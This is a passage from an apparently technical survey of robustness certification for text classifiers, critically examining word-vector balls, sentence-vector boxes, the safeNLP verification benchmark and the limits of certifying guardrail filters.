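The radii are tiny, from 0.0005 to 0.002. At 0.002, the method certified the sentiment label of 95 out of 100 sentences for BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT with 128 numbers per token. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, it certified the predicted next token for 20 of 50 texts. The results for a version with 355 million parameters cover only which token an attention head attends to most, not the model's output, and each text still took about 45 minutes. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier method by Ladner, Mhadhbi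 and Althoff (2025), which used a related kind of zonotope, became intractable at the scale of BERT.

The reported results are "certified" only in a qualified sense. The method carries bounds through several layers by replacing the network with a linear approximation and adding an allowance for the error. A provable allowance exists, but the reported results use a smaller one that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by 1.5 or 2. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, which is good evidence but not a proof over the ball.

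*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) places balls around the normalised vectors that a single attention head takes as input, not around word vectors. Its certificate bounds how far that head's output can move in a chosen direction. In later layers, these input vectors depend on the other words in the text, so swapping one word can change many of them. The radii range from 0.1% to 5% of each vector's length, and there is no simple way to convert them into radii around word vectors.

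The study is still useful because it measures how loose linear bounds are. Across all 144 heads of the smaller GPT-2, their median error was about 4 to 22 times that of a slower, more precise method. Ataei attributes this to bounding each operation separately, which combines the worst cases of every operation even though no single input produces them all.

An efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for a single attention head when each token comes from a finite list of substitutes, but the problem is NP-hard when all tokens vary in boxes, even with only two tokens. Lists are therefore easier than boxes in this setting, although researchers often replace a list with a continuous region to make the proof tractable.

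### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa and colleagues approach the ball from both sides. They define the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which the classifier's answer is constant throughout the ball. A certified radius can never exceed it. It can never exceed the distance to a text with a different answer either, so

certified radius ≤ maximal safe radius ≤ distance to any text with another label

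The lower bound comes from adapted versions of two existing verifiers based on linear bounds, one for convolutional networks and one for LSTMs, which read a text word by word. The upper bound comes from a search for real words that change the label. The search builds a tree of replacements, starting with one word and then replacing more, and mostly explores branches that reduce the network's confidence.

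They also varied how many numbers represent each word. Before training, they rescaled every coordinate so that the vocabulary spans the range from 0 to 1. All words then lie in a cube whose diameter, the distance between opposite corners, is √d for d coordinates. With vectors learned together with the classifier, the average certified ℓ2 radii for one changed word were:

| Numbers per word | Diameter | Radius on SST | Share of diameter | Radius on IMDB | Share of diameter |
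|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.623 | 28% | 1.358 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.449 | 14% | 2.134 | 67% |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.116 | 2.3% | 1.234 | 25% |
| 50 | 7.07 | 0.029 | 0.4% | 0.394 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.023 | 0.2% | 0.310 | 3.1% |

On IMDB, accuracy stayed at 78% to 79% while the share of the diameter fell from about two thirds to 3%. On SST, accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that small embeddings are more robust, and report that the word search shows the same trend.

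For SST with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, a standard pretrained set, the lower bound averaged 0.7% of the diameter and the upper bound 65%. The upper average is high mostly because it counts the full diameter whenever the search found no label-changing word, and the search seems to have found one for only 37% of the words. The replacements it did find were apparently about 5% of the diameter away on average.

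The search also checks grammar but not meaning. In one positive review, it replaced "many" with "worst" and the predicted label changed to negative, which may well have been correct for the new text. A model that correctly classifies both "good" and "bad" cannot have a safe radius larger than the distance between their vectors, so a larger radius is not always better.

For some film reviews, the certified radius of a word was larger than the diameter of the whole embedding. The ball then contains every word in the vocabulary, so no replacement at that position can change the label, even an antonym or a nonsense word. These radii occurred with a ten-dimensional embedding and a vocabulary of 88,587 words. Such a result is plausible for reviews of up to 100 words, where one word rarely decides the verdict.

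This is a complete guarantee about texts, obtained from a ball, but a single position doesn't require a ball. Running the network once for each of the 88,587 words gives an exact answer without any relaxation, and takes little compute for a small network. With two positions, there are 7.8 billion word combinations for each pair, and a proof over vectors starts to become worthwhile.

### What a ball offers a defender

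Suppose we add the word "decent" to the four-word language at (0.3, 0.3). A certificate for the list "good", "fine" and "great" doesn't cover it, but one for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.707 around "good" does, since "decent" is only 0.424 away. The defender doesn't have to predict which words the attacker will use, and can check later whether the certificate covers a particular word by measuring its distance from the original. When several positions in the text have balls, the same proof covers every combination of the words inside them.

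A radius is also a single number, so it is easy to use for ranking texts or the words within a text. A small radius for a word suggests that the classifier depends heavily on it. Shi and colleagues tested this on 100 sentences from SST, where people had rated single words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). They divided each word's radius by the length of its vector and picked the word with the smallest result from each sentence. These words were on average 0.57 points from neutral, compared with 0.47 for words picked using the gradient, the usual measure of sensitivity. The words with the largest radii averaged 0.01 points from neutral, compared with 0.40 for the words ranked least important using the gradient.

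Balls also have a practical advantage, because most verification software already accepts them. La Malfa and colleagues could adapt two existing tools, and Liu and colleagues took their method of choosing limits from work on ordinary ReLU networks. Improvements to image verifiers can often be applied to text with little extra effort. Using balls also avoids having to decide which words are synonyms.

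### The radius depends on the coordinates

All these advantages depend on distances between vectors, which can change without affecting the classifier's predictions. Multiplying the four vectors of the toy language by ten and dividing the weights by ten leaves every word's score, and therefore every text's label, unchanged. The certified ℓ2 radius of "good" still rises from 0.707 to 7.07, although the classifier is not ten times as robust.

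A change of coordinates can also scale some directions more than others. Shrinking the plane fourfold along the diagonal (1, 1) moves "fine" to (0.25, 0.25) and "great" to (−0.25, −0.25). "Bad" stays where it is, because its direction from "good" is perpendicular to the diagonal. The weights would normally have to change to compensate, but (1, −1) is also perpendicular to the diagonal, so they stay the same. All four scores and the radius of 0.707 are unchanged, but "fine" and "great" are now 0.354 from "good", so the ball around "good" contains three words instead of one.

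For any network, applying an invertible linear map to the word vectors and its inverse before the first layer leaves the label of every text unchanged. A ball in the new coordinates corresponds to an ellipsoid in the old ones, so choosing coordinates amounts to choosing the shape of the region. No choice can bring "bad" into a certified ball around "good", because "bad" has a negative score. If the map shrinks the plane in the direction of "bad", its inverse increases the weights, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

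Rescaling the embedding space can even reverse which word a classifier appears more sensitive to. Suppose a two-word text has a score of 1, and the classifier applies the weights (1, −1) to the first word's vector and (0.5, 0.5) to the second's. The certified radii are 0.707 and 1.414, so the classifier appears more sensitive to the first word. After the fourfold squeeze along (1, 1), the second word's weights must become (2, 2) for the classifier to treat every text as before. The first radius stays the same but the second falls to 0.354, so the classifier now appears more sensitive to the second word.

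A certified radius can thus be used to compare two verifiers on the same network with the same vectors, as Liu and colleagues do. It can also be used to rank inputs relative to a particular embedding, and the test on SST suggests that the trained coordinates are informative enough to make this ranking useful. It cannot show that one network is more robust than another with different vectors, or measure how many texts the certificate covers.

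This is a practical problem, because real embeddings differ greatly in scale. Before rescaling, the diameters in the study by La Malfa and colleagues ranged from 0.61 to 21.15. They divide radii by the diameter partly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues use the distance between neighbouring tokens instead, and describe their radii of 0.001 and 0.002 as 3% to 7% of the distance between the closest two tokens in BERT-tiny. In the toy language, these corrections give:

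| | Original | All vectors times ten | Squeezed along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ℓ2 radius of "good" | 0.707 | 7.07 | 0.707 |
| Largest distance between two words | 2.83 | 28.3 | 1.18 |
| Distance from "good" to its nearest neighbour | 1.13 | 11.3 | 0.354 |
| Radius divided by largest distance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Radius divided by neighbour distance | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.00 |

Both corrections remove the effect of multiplying by ten, but not the effect of the squeeze. The neighbour ratio is the more informative of the two, since a value below 1 shows that the ball contains no other word. Scaling each coordinate to the range of the vocabulary, as La Malfa and colleagues did, also doesn't help against a squeeze along a diagonal. They acknowledge the related limit that, for high-dimensional vectors such as GloVe's, a single distance does not retain enough information to judge how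 much a change of word matters.

A more thorough correction would use the covariance of the word vectors to measure distance relative to the vocabulary's spread in each direction. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect this distance. In the toy language, both before and after the squeeze, the ball around "good" has radius 1.44, and "fine" and "great" are each 1.41 from its center, so the ball contains all three words.

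However, the result now depends on the rest of the vocabulary. Adding the word "terrible" at (−1.6, 1.6) to the original four reduces the radius of "good" to 0.78 and increases its distance to "fine" and "great" to 1.58, so the ball contains only "good" again.

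## Whether a certified region contains any other text

In the last example, distances depended on the spread of the whole vocabulary, so adding the word "terrible" changed the shape of the certified ball around "good". The ball then contained one word instead of three, although the classifier had not changed. What a certificate over a ball proves about texts depends on how many words the ball contains, which can't be read from the certificate.

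### From a ball to the words inside it

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, compare two properties. A classifier has local continuous robustness at a text if it gives the same answer for every vector within distance ε of the text's embedding. It has local discrete robustness if it gives the same answer for every vector in that ball that embeds an actual text. They state that continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but that the converse is generally false.

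The implication holds for the same reason that a relaxation works: the embedded texts in the ball form a subset of the ball.

The converse is false, since a classifier can be robust at every word in a ball but not at every vector in it. In the four-word language with "decent" added at (0.3, 0.3), the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around "good" contains two words, "good" and "decent". Both score 1, so the classifier is robust at every word in the ball. The ball also contains the vector (−0.6, 0.6), which is 0.849 from the centre and scores −0.2. No word has this vector, but a sound verifier must still reject the ball because of it.

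La Malfa and Kwiatkowska see this as a serious defect. The certified ball around "good" has to stop at radius 0.707 because the score reaches zero at (−0.5, 0.5), which is not a word either. The nearest word with a negative score is "bad", at a distance of 1.131, so an attacker who can only submit words cannot make the score negative at any shorter distance.

Continuous robustness is a well-defined property for language, so calling it ill-posed is too harsh. When it holds, the conclusion about words is true. However, that conclusion can be empty, and papers on certification usually don't check whether the region contains any other text. Without "decent", the ball of radius 0.707 contains only "good", so the conclusion is only that the classifier gives "good" the same answer as "good". Changing the norm doesn't help, because "fine" and "great" are always exactly twice as far away as the certified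 radius. The radii under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are 1, 0.707 and 0.5, and the distances are 2, 1.414 and 1.

For word vectors, anyone can check whether a certified region contains any text besides the original by measuring the distance from the word at each position to every word in the vocabulary. This means computing five million distances for a 100-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000. If each position has its own ball, the number of certified texts is the product of the number of words in each ball. The balls that Zhang and colleagues certified for BERT-tiny were too small to contain a second token, so each of those proofs covers only the original sequence of tokens.

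The words in the proposition are those within ε, and they need not be synonyms. A ball covers a synonym list only if it contains every word on the list. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also point out that neither property covers more than simple edits such as replacing words. Robustness at "the movie was good" may extend to "the film was nice", but not to "an enjoyable thriller". They prefer to measure a classifier's average accuracy on texts generated by a linguistic rule, such as negating the verdict of a review. This covers much more of language, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

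### Regions around whole sentences

A certificate can cover "an enjoyable thriller" if the region consists of sentence vectors instead of word vectors. A sentence encoder turns a text of any length into one vector, so a region around one sentence may contain paraphrases, longer versions and misspelled ones. The embedding gap is most troublesome here because nobody can list the texts inside the region. A vocabulary is short enough to check word by word, but there is no such list of sentences, and the encoder cannot be run backwards to turn vectors into text.

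Casadio and colleagues use sampling to estimate how much other text the regions contain. They generate many sentences similar to the original ones, embed them, and measure generalisability, the share of these new vectors that fall inside the regions. They also measure verifiability, the share of regions for which a verifier proves that every vector gets the intended label. A set of regions can have 100% verifiability and contain no new sentences.

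Casadio and colleagues used two collections of questions that a chatbot may need to recognise reliably. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 entries and concerns laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The user asks whether the other party is a machine in 2,720 entries and asks or says something else in 3,400. The other 680 are unclear, and Casadio and colleagues counted them as positive as a precaution. The medical collection has 2,917 questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs and other sources. Of these, 1,417 are medical questions, which a chatbot's operator may want to prevent it from answering.

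The encoder was Sentence-BERT, and the classifier was a small network of about 4,200 parameters that takes 30 numbers, passes them through 128 ReLU units and returns two scores. It correctly classified 93.57% of the robot test questions and 94.49% of the medical ones. The certificates apply only to this network. The encoder is a fixed function and was not verified.

All the regions surround positive sentences, 3,400 in the robot data and 989 in the medical data. The negative class contains everything else, so its sentences have no common meaning for a region to capture.

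### Cubes: provable or populated

The simplest region is an ℓ∞ cube around each sentence vector. The next table shows the results for cubes of two radii and for one large box around all positive sentences, which Casadio and colleagues shrank until it contained no negative ones. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and tested on 144,500 altered versions of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones.

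| Regions | Robot: verified | Robot: test sentences inside | Medical: verified | Medical: test sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One large box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The small medical cubes have the highest verifiability in the table, but all 989 of them together contain only 10 of the 11,209 test sentences. Nearly every certificate therefore covers just one known sentence, which the classifier could have labelled without any proof.

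The larger cubes contain far more sentences, but hardly any of these cubes are certified. The columns for test sentences count the sentences in every region, whether or not the verifier succeeded. On the robot data with ε = 0.05, 38.47% of the test sentences lie inside a cube, but none of those cubes is certified, so none of these sentences has a guarantee. A single figure for the share of sentences inside verified regions would be more useful than separate figures for sentences contained and regions verified.

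Part of this trade-off comes from the verifier. Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with Marabou, a complete verifier, which proved 37.96% of the medical cubes at ε = 0.05, compared with 5.00% for ERAN. On the robot data, Marabou proved only 1.79%. The medical network was therefore much more robust than ERAN's result showed, but the robot network seems to give the same classification throughout only a few of its large cubes.

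### Boxes around reworded sentences

A cube extends equally far in all 30 directions, although rewording a sentence moves its vector more in some directions than in others. Casadio and colleagues therefore also let examples determine the region. They take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", generate several variants, embed them all, and draw the smallest box around the vectors. One variant lacks the word "me", another ends in "chatbot a", and a third has "were" in place of "are". To make the boxes tighter, they first rotate the coordinates to match the directions in which the data vary most. (The convex hull would fit even more closely, but they judge it too expensive to compute in 30 dimensions.)

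The boxes for the robot data were shaped using six kinds of changes to words. The boxes for the medical data were shaped using Polyjuice, a program built on the language model GPT-2 that generates altered versions of whole sentences.

| Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Test sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes around word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
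| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes around Polyjuice versions | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that boxes built from examples are both more verifiable and more generalisable than cubes. Their results support the first claim well. Both verifiers prove more boxes than cubes on both data sets. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the boxes have a larger average volume than the cubes, by 28% on the robot data and about 200-fold on the medical data. (In 30 dimensions, a 200-fold volume requires sides only about 19% longer.) A box can avoid the vectors at which the classifier's answer changes by being narrow in the right directions.

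The evidence that the boxes generalise better than the cubes is weak. On the medical data, the boxes contain 3,222 of the 11,209 test sentences and the cubes contain 3,194, a difference of only 28. On the robot data, the boxes contain 13,290 more of the 144,500 test sentences, but the test favours them because six of the eleven kinds of change used to make the test sentences were also used to construct the boxes. There are only nine ways to delete one word from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and even fewer ways to change its tense, so a test sentence can easily be identical to one the box was built to contain. A fairer test would use questions written by other people, or by a program that was not used to construct the boxes.

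### Training on the boxes, and the choice of verifier

Adversarial training can increase the share of boxes that a verifier can prove. Casadio and colleagues used a version that searches each box for a vector the network gets badly wrong, then trains the network on it. On the robot data, this raised the share of word-change boxes that Marabou could prove from 11.69% to 45.12%. On the medical data, the share of Polyjuice boxes rose from 61.57% to 82.24%. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

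Adding the altered sentences to the training data did not work. The robot figure stayed almost unchanged, at 11.30%, and the medical figure fell to 38.22%. This makes sense because a verifier checks every vector in the box, while ordinary training on a few sentences does not constrain the network's output on the vectors between them.

The same trained medical network also shows how much verifiability depends on the verifier. For the Polyjuice boxes, the results were:

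| Verifier | Region | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | boxes | 29.10% |

CORA's result for boxes understates the network's robustness, which it proved on less than a third of them. Marabou is complete in principle, so it presumably ran out of time on the boxes that only α,β-CROWN could prove. CORA's result nearly doubled when zonotopes replaced the boxes, which again suggests that a closer fit helps.

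### A test that the boxes could not fail

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues made up to 16 variants of each sentence, using a combination of character changes, word changes and complete rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023. This time they counted only test sentences inside verified boxes, which is a more useful figure.

| Data | Network | Boxes verified | Test sentences inside verified boxes |
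|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot | trained on the boxes | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Medical | ordinary training | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical | trained on the boxes | 70.61% | 70.05% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, apparently because the medical test collection is the same set of sentences from which the boxes were made. Sixteen variants of each of the 989 medical sentences would give 15,824 variants. Vicuna's output is 294 rephrasings short of that, which leaves 15,530, exactly the size of the test collection. If the sets are the same, every test sentence lies in its own box by construction, and the share of test sentences inside verified boxes must be close to the share of boxes verified. The figure of about 70%, which Casadio and colleagues take as evidence that the approach generalises well, seems to show only that the verifier succeeded on about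 70% of the boxes.

Verifiability also depends on the encoder. On the medical data, the trained network's verifiability was 70.61% with the small Sentence-BERT encoder (22 million parameters), but 20.19% and 24.92% with two GPT-based encoders (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters). Casadio and colleagues connect this difference with volume, since the boxes for the larger encoders have 10⁵² to 10⁵⁵ times the volume. In 30 dimensions, this requires sides only about 54 to 68 times as long. Rescaling an encoder's output would also change the volume, so volumes from different encoders are no more comparable than radii are.

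### Sentences that don't belong in the region

A region can also contain words that should change the label. Suppose the toy vocabulary includes "overrated", with the vector (0.2, 0.1). It is 0.224 from "good", well inside the certified ball, and it scores 1.1. The certificate is correct, since the classifier predicts the same label throughout the ball, but that label is wrong for "overrated".

Casadio and colleagues measure embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one embedded sentence of the other class. It can arise because the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together, or because the program that generates the variants changes the meaning and so stretches the region in the wrong direction. In their example of the second failure, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation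 with someone?", dropping the question of whether the chatbot is human.

Two people judged whether the original label still applied to 290 of the variants. They found that it did for 85% to 98% of the rule-based changes, depending on the judge and the data, and for 70% to 88% of Vicuna's rephrasings. These percentages are rough because the two judges often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. Vicuna also produced some rephrasings that no user would write, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!"

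Filtering out variants whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original raised verifiability from 15.92% to 21.89% on the robot data and from 70.61% to 73.47% on the medical data. However, the filter relies on the encoder to measure similarity, and whether the encoder does this accurately is one of the things in doubt.

Measured embedding error was low. It was highest for the robot network trained with the filter, where 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained a sentence of the other class. However, only about 744 of the 3,400 boxes were verified, and 3 out of 744 is 0.4%. In total, 101 of 40,270 negative test sentences fell inside a verified box. On the medical data, none did.

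Some of the errors come from doubtful labels. The robot data include "are robot you you a" as a negative example because it is ungrammatical, but shuffling the words of a positive question can produce almost the same text. Others are clear mistakes, such as "You a chump", a variant of the negative example "Are you a chump?" The low figures are encouraging, but they come from altered versions of sentences already in the data. Such tests can reveal an embedding error but cannot rule one out, because a box may contain a text of the wrong class that nobody has tried.

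The harm from a wrongly labelled text in a certified region depends on which label the proof guarantees. A harmless question certified as "medical question, do not answer" is refused unnecessarily, while a dangerous question certified as "safe to answer" gets answered. Casadio and colleagues therefore certify only the class that the operator wants to catch.

### safeNLP

In 2024 the group turned this approach into safeNLP, the first language benchmark in the annual verification contest. It has 1,080 boxes selected at random from the robot and medical data, with one adversarially trained network for each data set. The boxes surround variants at all three levels, from single characters to Vicuna's rephrasings. A tool has 20 seconds to prove that every vector in a box gets the positive label or to find one that doesn't. If every box took the full 20 seconds, the benchmark would take six hours,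 the most the contest allows for one benchmark.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of that year's contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

| Tool | Boxes proved | Boxes refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 |
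| SobolBox | 795 | 215 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, determined whether the property holds for every box. It holds for 433 of them (40%) and fails for the other 60%. A better verifier cannot raise that percentage, so raising it would require different networks or different boxes.

SobolBox samples points from the box and reports success if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. It reported 795 "proofs" this way. If α,β-CROWN's 647 counterexamples are right, at least 362 of those 795 reports are wrong, even though the boxes have only 30 dimensions and the networks are tiny.

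The counterexample that refutes a safeNLP box is a list of 30 numbers that the network assigns to the negative class. In an image benchmark, one can usually round a counterexample to a picture and look at it. For safeNLP, nobody knows whether any sentence has that vector or one close to it, and the benchmark doesn't check. The 647 refutations therefore show that 647 boxes cannot be certified, but not that a user could phrase a question so that the network misclassifies it.

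The 2026 contest used safeNLP again, with the same number of boxes and the same time limit. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for counterexamples. The vector must now lie inside the box with no tolerance, and a result that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. These rules deal with rounding errors and still don't require the vector to correspond to a sentence.

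### Filters and guardrails

Casadio and colleagues propose placing a verified network in front of a chatbot as a filter, because the chatbot is far too large to verify. They put the limit for the verifier α,β-CROWN at tens of millions of parameters, and even the basic version of BERT has 110 million. The filter could, for example, redirect medical questions to a rule-based system with fixed answers.

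They suggest using the verified regions together with the network, so that the network can catch questions outside the regions. The regions add nothing to this combination, because the network already gives the positive label to every question inside them. The combination therefore catches exactly the questions that the network catches alone. Checking whether a new question lies in a region doesn't help either, because the operator has to embed the question first, and the network then needs only about 4,100 multiplications to classify it.

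The certificate guarantees in advance that any question whose vector falls in the region will get the positive label, whatever its wording or length. But the operator can't tell which questions those are until someone writes and embeds them.

This limitation is even clearer for the guardrail classifiers that Kezins and colleagues studied, whose last step depends only on the weighted sum w·x + b, where x is the prompt's vector. Suppose that a developer draws a box around the vectors of known harmful prompts, with limits l and u for each coordinate. A single step of interval bound propagation gives the lowest score in the box:

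lowest score = b + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over positive wⱼ) + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over negative wⱼ)

For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and suppose the classifier flags a prompt when its score is above 0. Two harmful prompts have vectors (1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2), with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, so the classifier flags both. The box around them runs from 0.6 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. Its lowest score is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, at the corner (0.6, 0.8), so the proof fails. We don't know whether any prompt has a vector near that corner.

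The score, by contrast, never falls below 0.5 on the straight line between the two prompts, because the score of a weighted average of vectors is the weighted average of their scores. Certifying the convex hull of the known prompts therefore only requires running the classifier on each prompt.

These calculations are exact and take almost no time, even if the transformer has eight billion parameters, because they don't involve the transformer. For the same reason, a developer can learn little about prompts from them. The classifier flags every vector x for which w·x + b is above its threshold. These vectors form a half-space, which is the largest region that can be certified and follows from the classifier's definition without any proof. The developer cannot use a certificate for a box inside this half-space to determine whether a reworded harmful prompt will still be flagged, because that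 depends on where the transformer places the new wording.

Where the region sits in the network affects how hard the proof is and what it means. A proof that starts from word vectors must cover every layer, but the developer can check which words are in the region. Starting just before the final score makes the proof trivial, but the developer no longer knows which texts the region contains. The developer can estimate this by rewording known harmful prompts, embedding the results and counting how many fall inside. This is ordinary testing, so it covers only the rewordings someone has tried.

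## Covering the swaps with a ball, or checking a ball only at its words

Nobody can list the sentences in a region of sentence vectors, but a program can check every word in a vocabulary. A defender can therefore connect balls around word vectors with word swaps in two direct ways. One is to enlarge the ball until it contains every swap on the attacker's list, so that a proof for the ball also covers the list. The other is to leave the ball unchanged and run the classifier only on the words inside it.

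### A ball that reaches every synonym

Researchers often treat a ball around a word's vector as a stand-in for word swaps. For example, *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) describes such balls as capturing word substitutions. But a ball captures only the substitutions whose vectors it reaches. The smallest radius that reaches all of them is the covering radius. If e(w) is the vector of the word w, the covering radius of a text x is

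ρ(x) = the largest ‖e(w) − e(xᵢ)‖ over all positions i and all words w in S(x, i)

Certifying a ball also certifies the word swaps if the covering radius is no larger than the certified radius for moving every word's vector at once, because the certified region then contains the whole substitution set.

In the four-word language, "fine" and "great" are both 1.414 from "good", so the covering radius of the list is 1.414. But "bad" is only 1.131 away, so the ball contains it too. Any classifier that labels all four words correctly must therefore fail this test, and a better verifier cannot help. Changing the norm doesn't help either, because "bad" is still inside the ball under ℓ∞ (distance 0.8, covering radius 1) and ℓ1 (distance 1.6, covering radius 2). Yet the classifier is robust on the list, as anyone can confirm by running it on three words.

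Someone who expects the exchange to work better with a real vocabulary is relying on three premises:

1. Words that preserve the meaning are closer to the original than words that change it.
2. The vectors that the classifier reads reflect meaning.
3. A given distance matters about equally in every direction.

### Are synonyms closer than opposites?

Words with opposite meanings often have nearby vectors when the vectors are learned from context. Counter-fitting seems to correct this, since Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the neighbours they examined. But those neighbours included about 22 unrelated words for every synonym, so a ball large enough to include the synonyms will usually also contain many words that are unacceptable as swaps.

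Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested the premise on sentence vectors. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings that kept the meaning and 15 edits that changed it, and three other language models checked the labels. Koomullil then compared the distance to the furthest rewording (the covering radius) with the distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit. The furthest rewording was closer than the nearest edit for 30% of the questions with an OpenAI encoder and for 20% with an open one. For the rest, no ball can contain all the rewordings without also containing a meaning-changing edit.

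The result depends heavily on the kind of edit. With the OpenAI encoder, the shares were:

| Rewordings | Meaning-changing edits | Questions where every rewording is closer |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, case and punctuation | another named entity | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | another named entity | 91.3% |
| Synonyms | negation | 83.6% |
| Free paraphrase | another named entity | 84.7% |
| Free paraphrase | one changed attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

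The share was 53% for synonyms compared with all the meaning-changing edits together. These figures are also optimistic, because a longer list of edits can only increase the distance to the furthest rewording and reduce the distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit.

When Koomullil repeated the test on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the premise held for 100% of them with one encoder and 98% with the other. These rates seem too high. For the median paragraph, the squared distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit exceeded the squared distance to the furthest rewording by 0.39. Since the vectors have length 1, the edit's cosine similarity to the original was at most 0.81. This is a large shift for one changed fact in 110 tokens, so the paragraph edits probably changed much more than the question edits did.

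### Does the classifier's embedding track meaning?

Synonyms that are close together in one vector space may be far apart in another. Jia and colleagues took their substitution lists from counter-fitted vectors, but their classifier uses different embeddings. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out more generally that a network can place similar inputs far apart, so robustness in its embedding space doesn't guarantee robustness to small changes in the input.

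Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse this mismatch mathematically. They measure closeness of meaning with one model, Sentence-BERT, and study how far a paraphrase can move the vector in another, FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial news. They approximate small rewordings by a continuous change u. The squared distance moved is then about uᵀBu in Sentence-BERT and uᵀAu in FinBERT, where the matrices A and B describe how sensitive each model is to each kind of change. The quantity of interest is

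λ* = the largest value of uᵀAu / uᵀBu over all changes u

which is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B. Suppose there are two independent kinds of rewording, and each moves the Sentence-BERT vector by 0.1. If one moves the FinBERT vector by 0.2 and the other by 1, λ* is (1/0.1)² = 100. A ball in FinBERT's space then needs a radius √100 = 10 times as large as the one in Sentence-BERT's space.

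To see whether this matters in practice, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari generated paraphrases of sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, and kept those that Sentence-BERT placed close to the original. There was a median of 35 per sentence. For about 39% of 185 sentences, at least one of them moved the vector far enough to change the label. (The true share may be higher, since a later analysis in the same paper uses 184 sentences with a label-changing paraphrase.)

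Some of these changes may have been correct, because nobody checked whether the paraphrases preserved the meaning. Koomullil shows that a sentence encoder can place a negated question closer to the original than a harmless rewording. The experiment still shows that the two models disagree about which texts are close, so a small radius in one may not cover the same texts in the other.

### Does distance matter equally in every direction?

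In the toy language, the synonyms of "good" lie along one diagonal and "bad" lies along the other. A region that is long in the first direction and narrow in the second would contain the whole list and exclude "bad", but a ball extends equally far in both directions.

The FinBERT study provides evidence that real embeddings have the same problem. FinBERT makes its decision from weighted sums over its vector, so only movement along the weights can change the label. The median λ* was about 110 times the corresponding figure for movement along the weights, or about 30 times when Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari estimated the geometry from actual paraphrases instead of mixtures of token vectors. These are ratios of squared distances, so the distances differ by factors of about 10 and 5. In this linear model, a ball that reaches the furthest paraphrase typically extends at least five times as far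 towards a different label as any paraphrase does. A verifier would reject many such balls even though no paraphrase changes the label.

Two results on images also suggest that equal distances in different directions seldom correspond to equal changes in meaning, though neither is about word swaps. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adds noise to vectors that describe a picture as a combination of interpretable concepts. At one noise level, certified accuracy was 0% with equal noise in all directions and 63.8% with noise shaped to fit the local geometry. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further and confines each change of meaning to a subspace, a flat slice through the embedding space.

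### DeepT and Text-CRS

DeepT's documentation lists embedding balls and synonym swaps as two separate threat models. For swaps, *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) reports a high success rate on long sequences when each word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The guarantee is about word swaps, but DeepT calculates with zonotopes, so it has to start from one that contains the vectors of the listed synonyms. That zonotope can be much narrower than a ball in some directions, so DeepT's success with synonyms isn't evidence that covering them with a ball would work.

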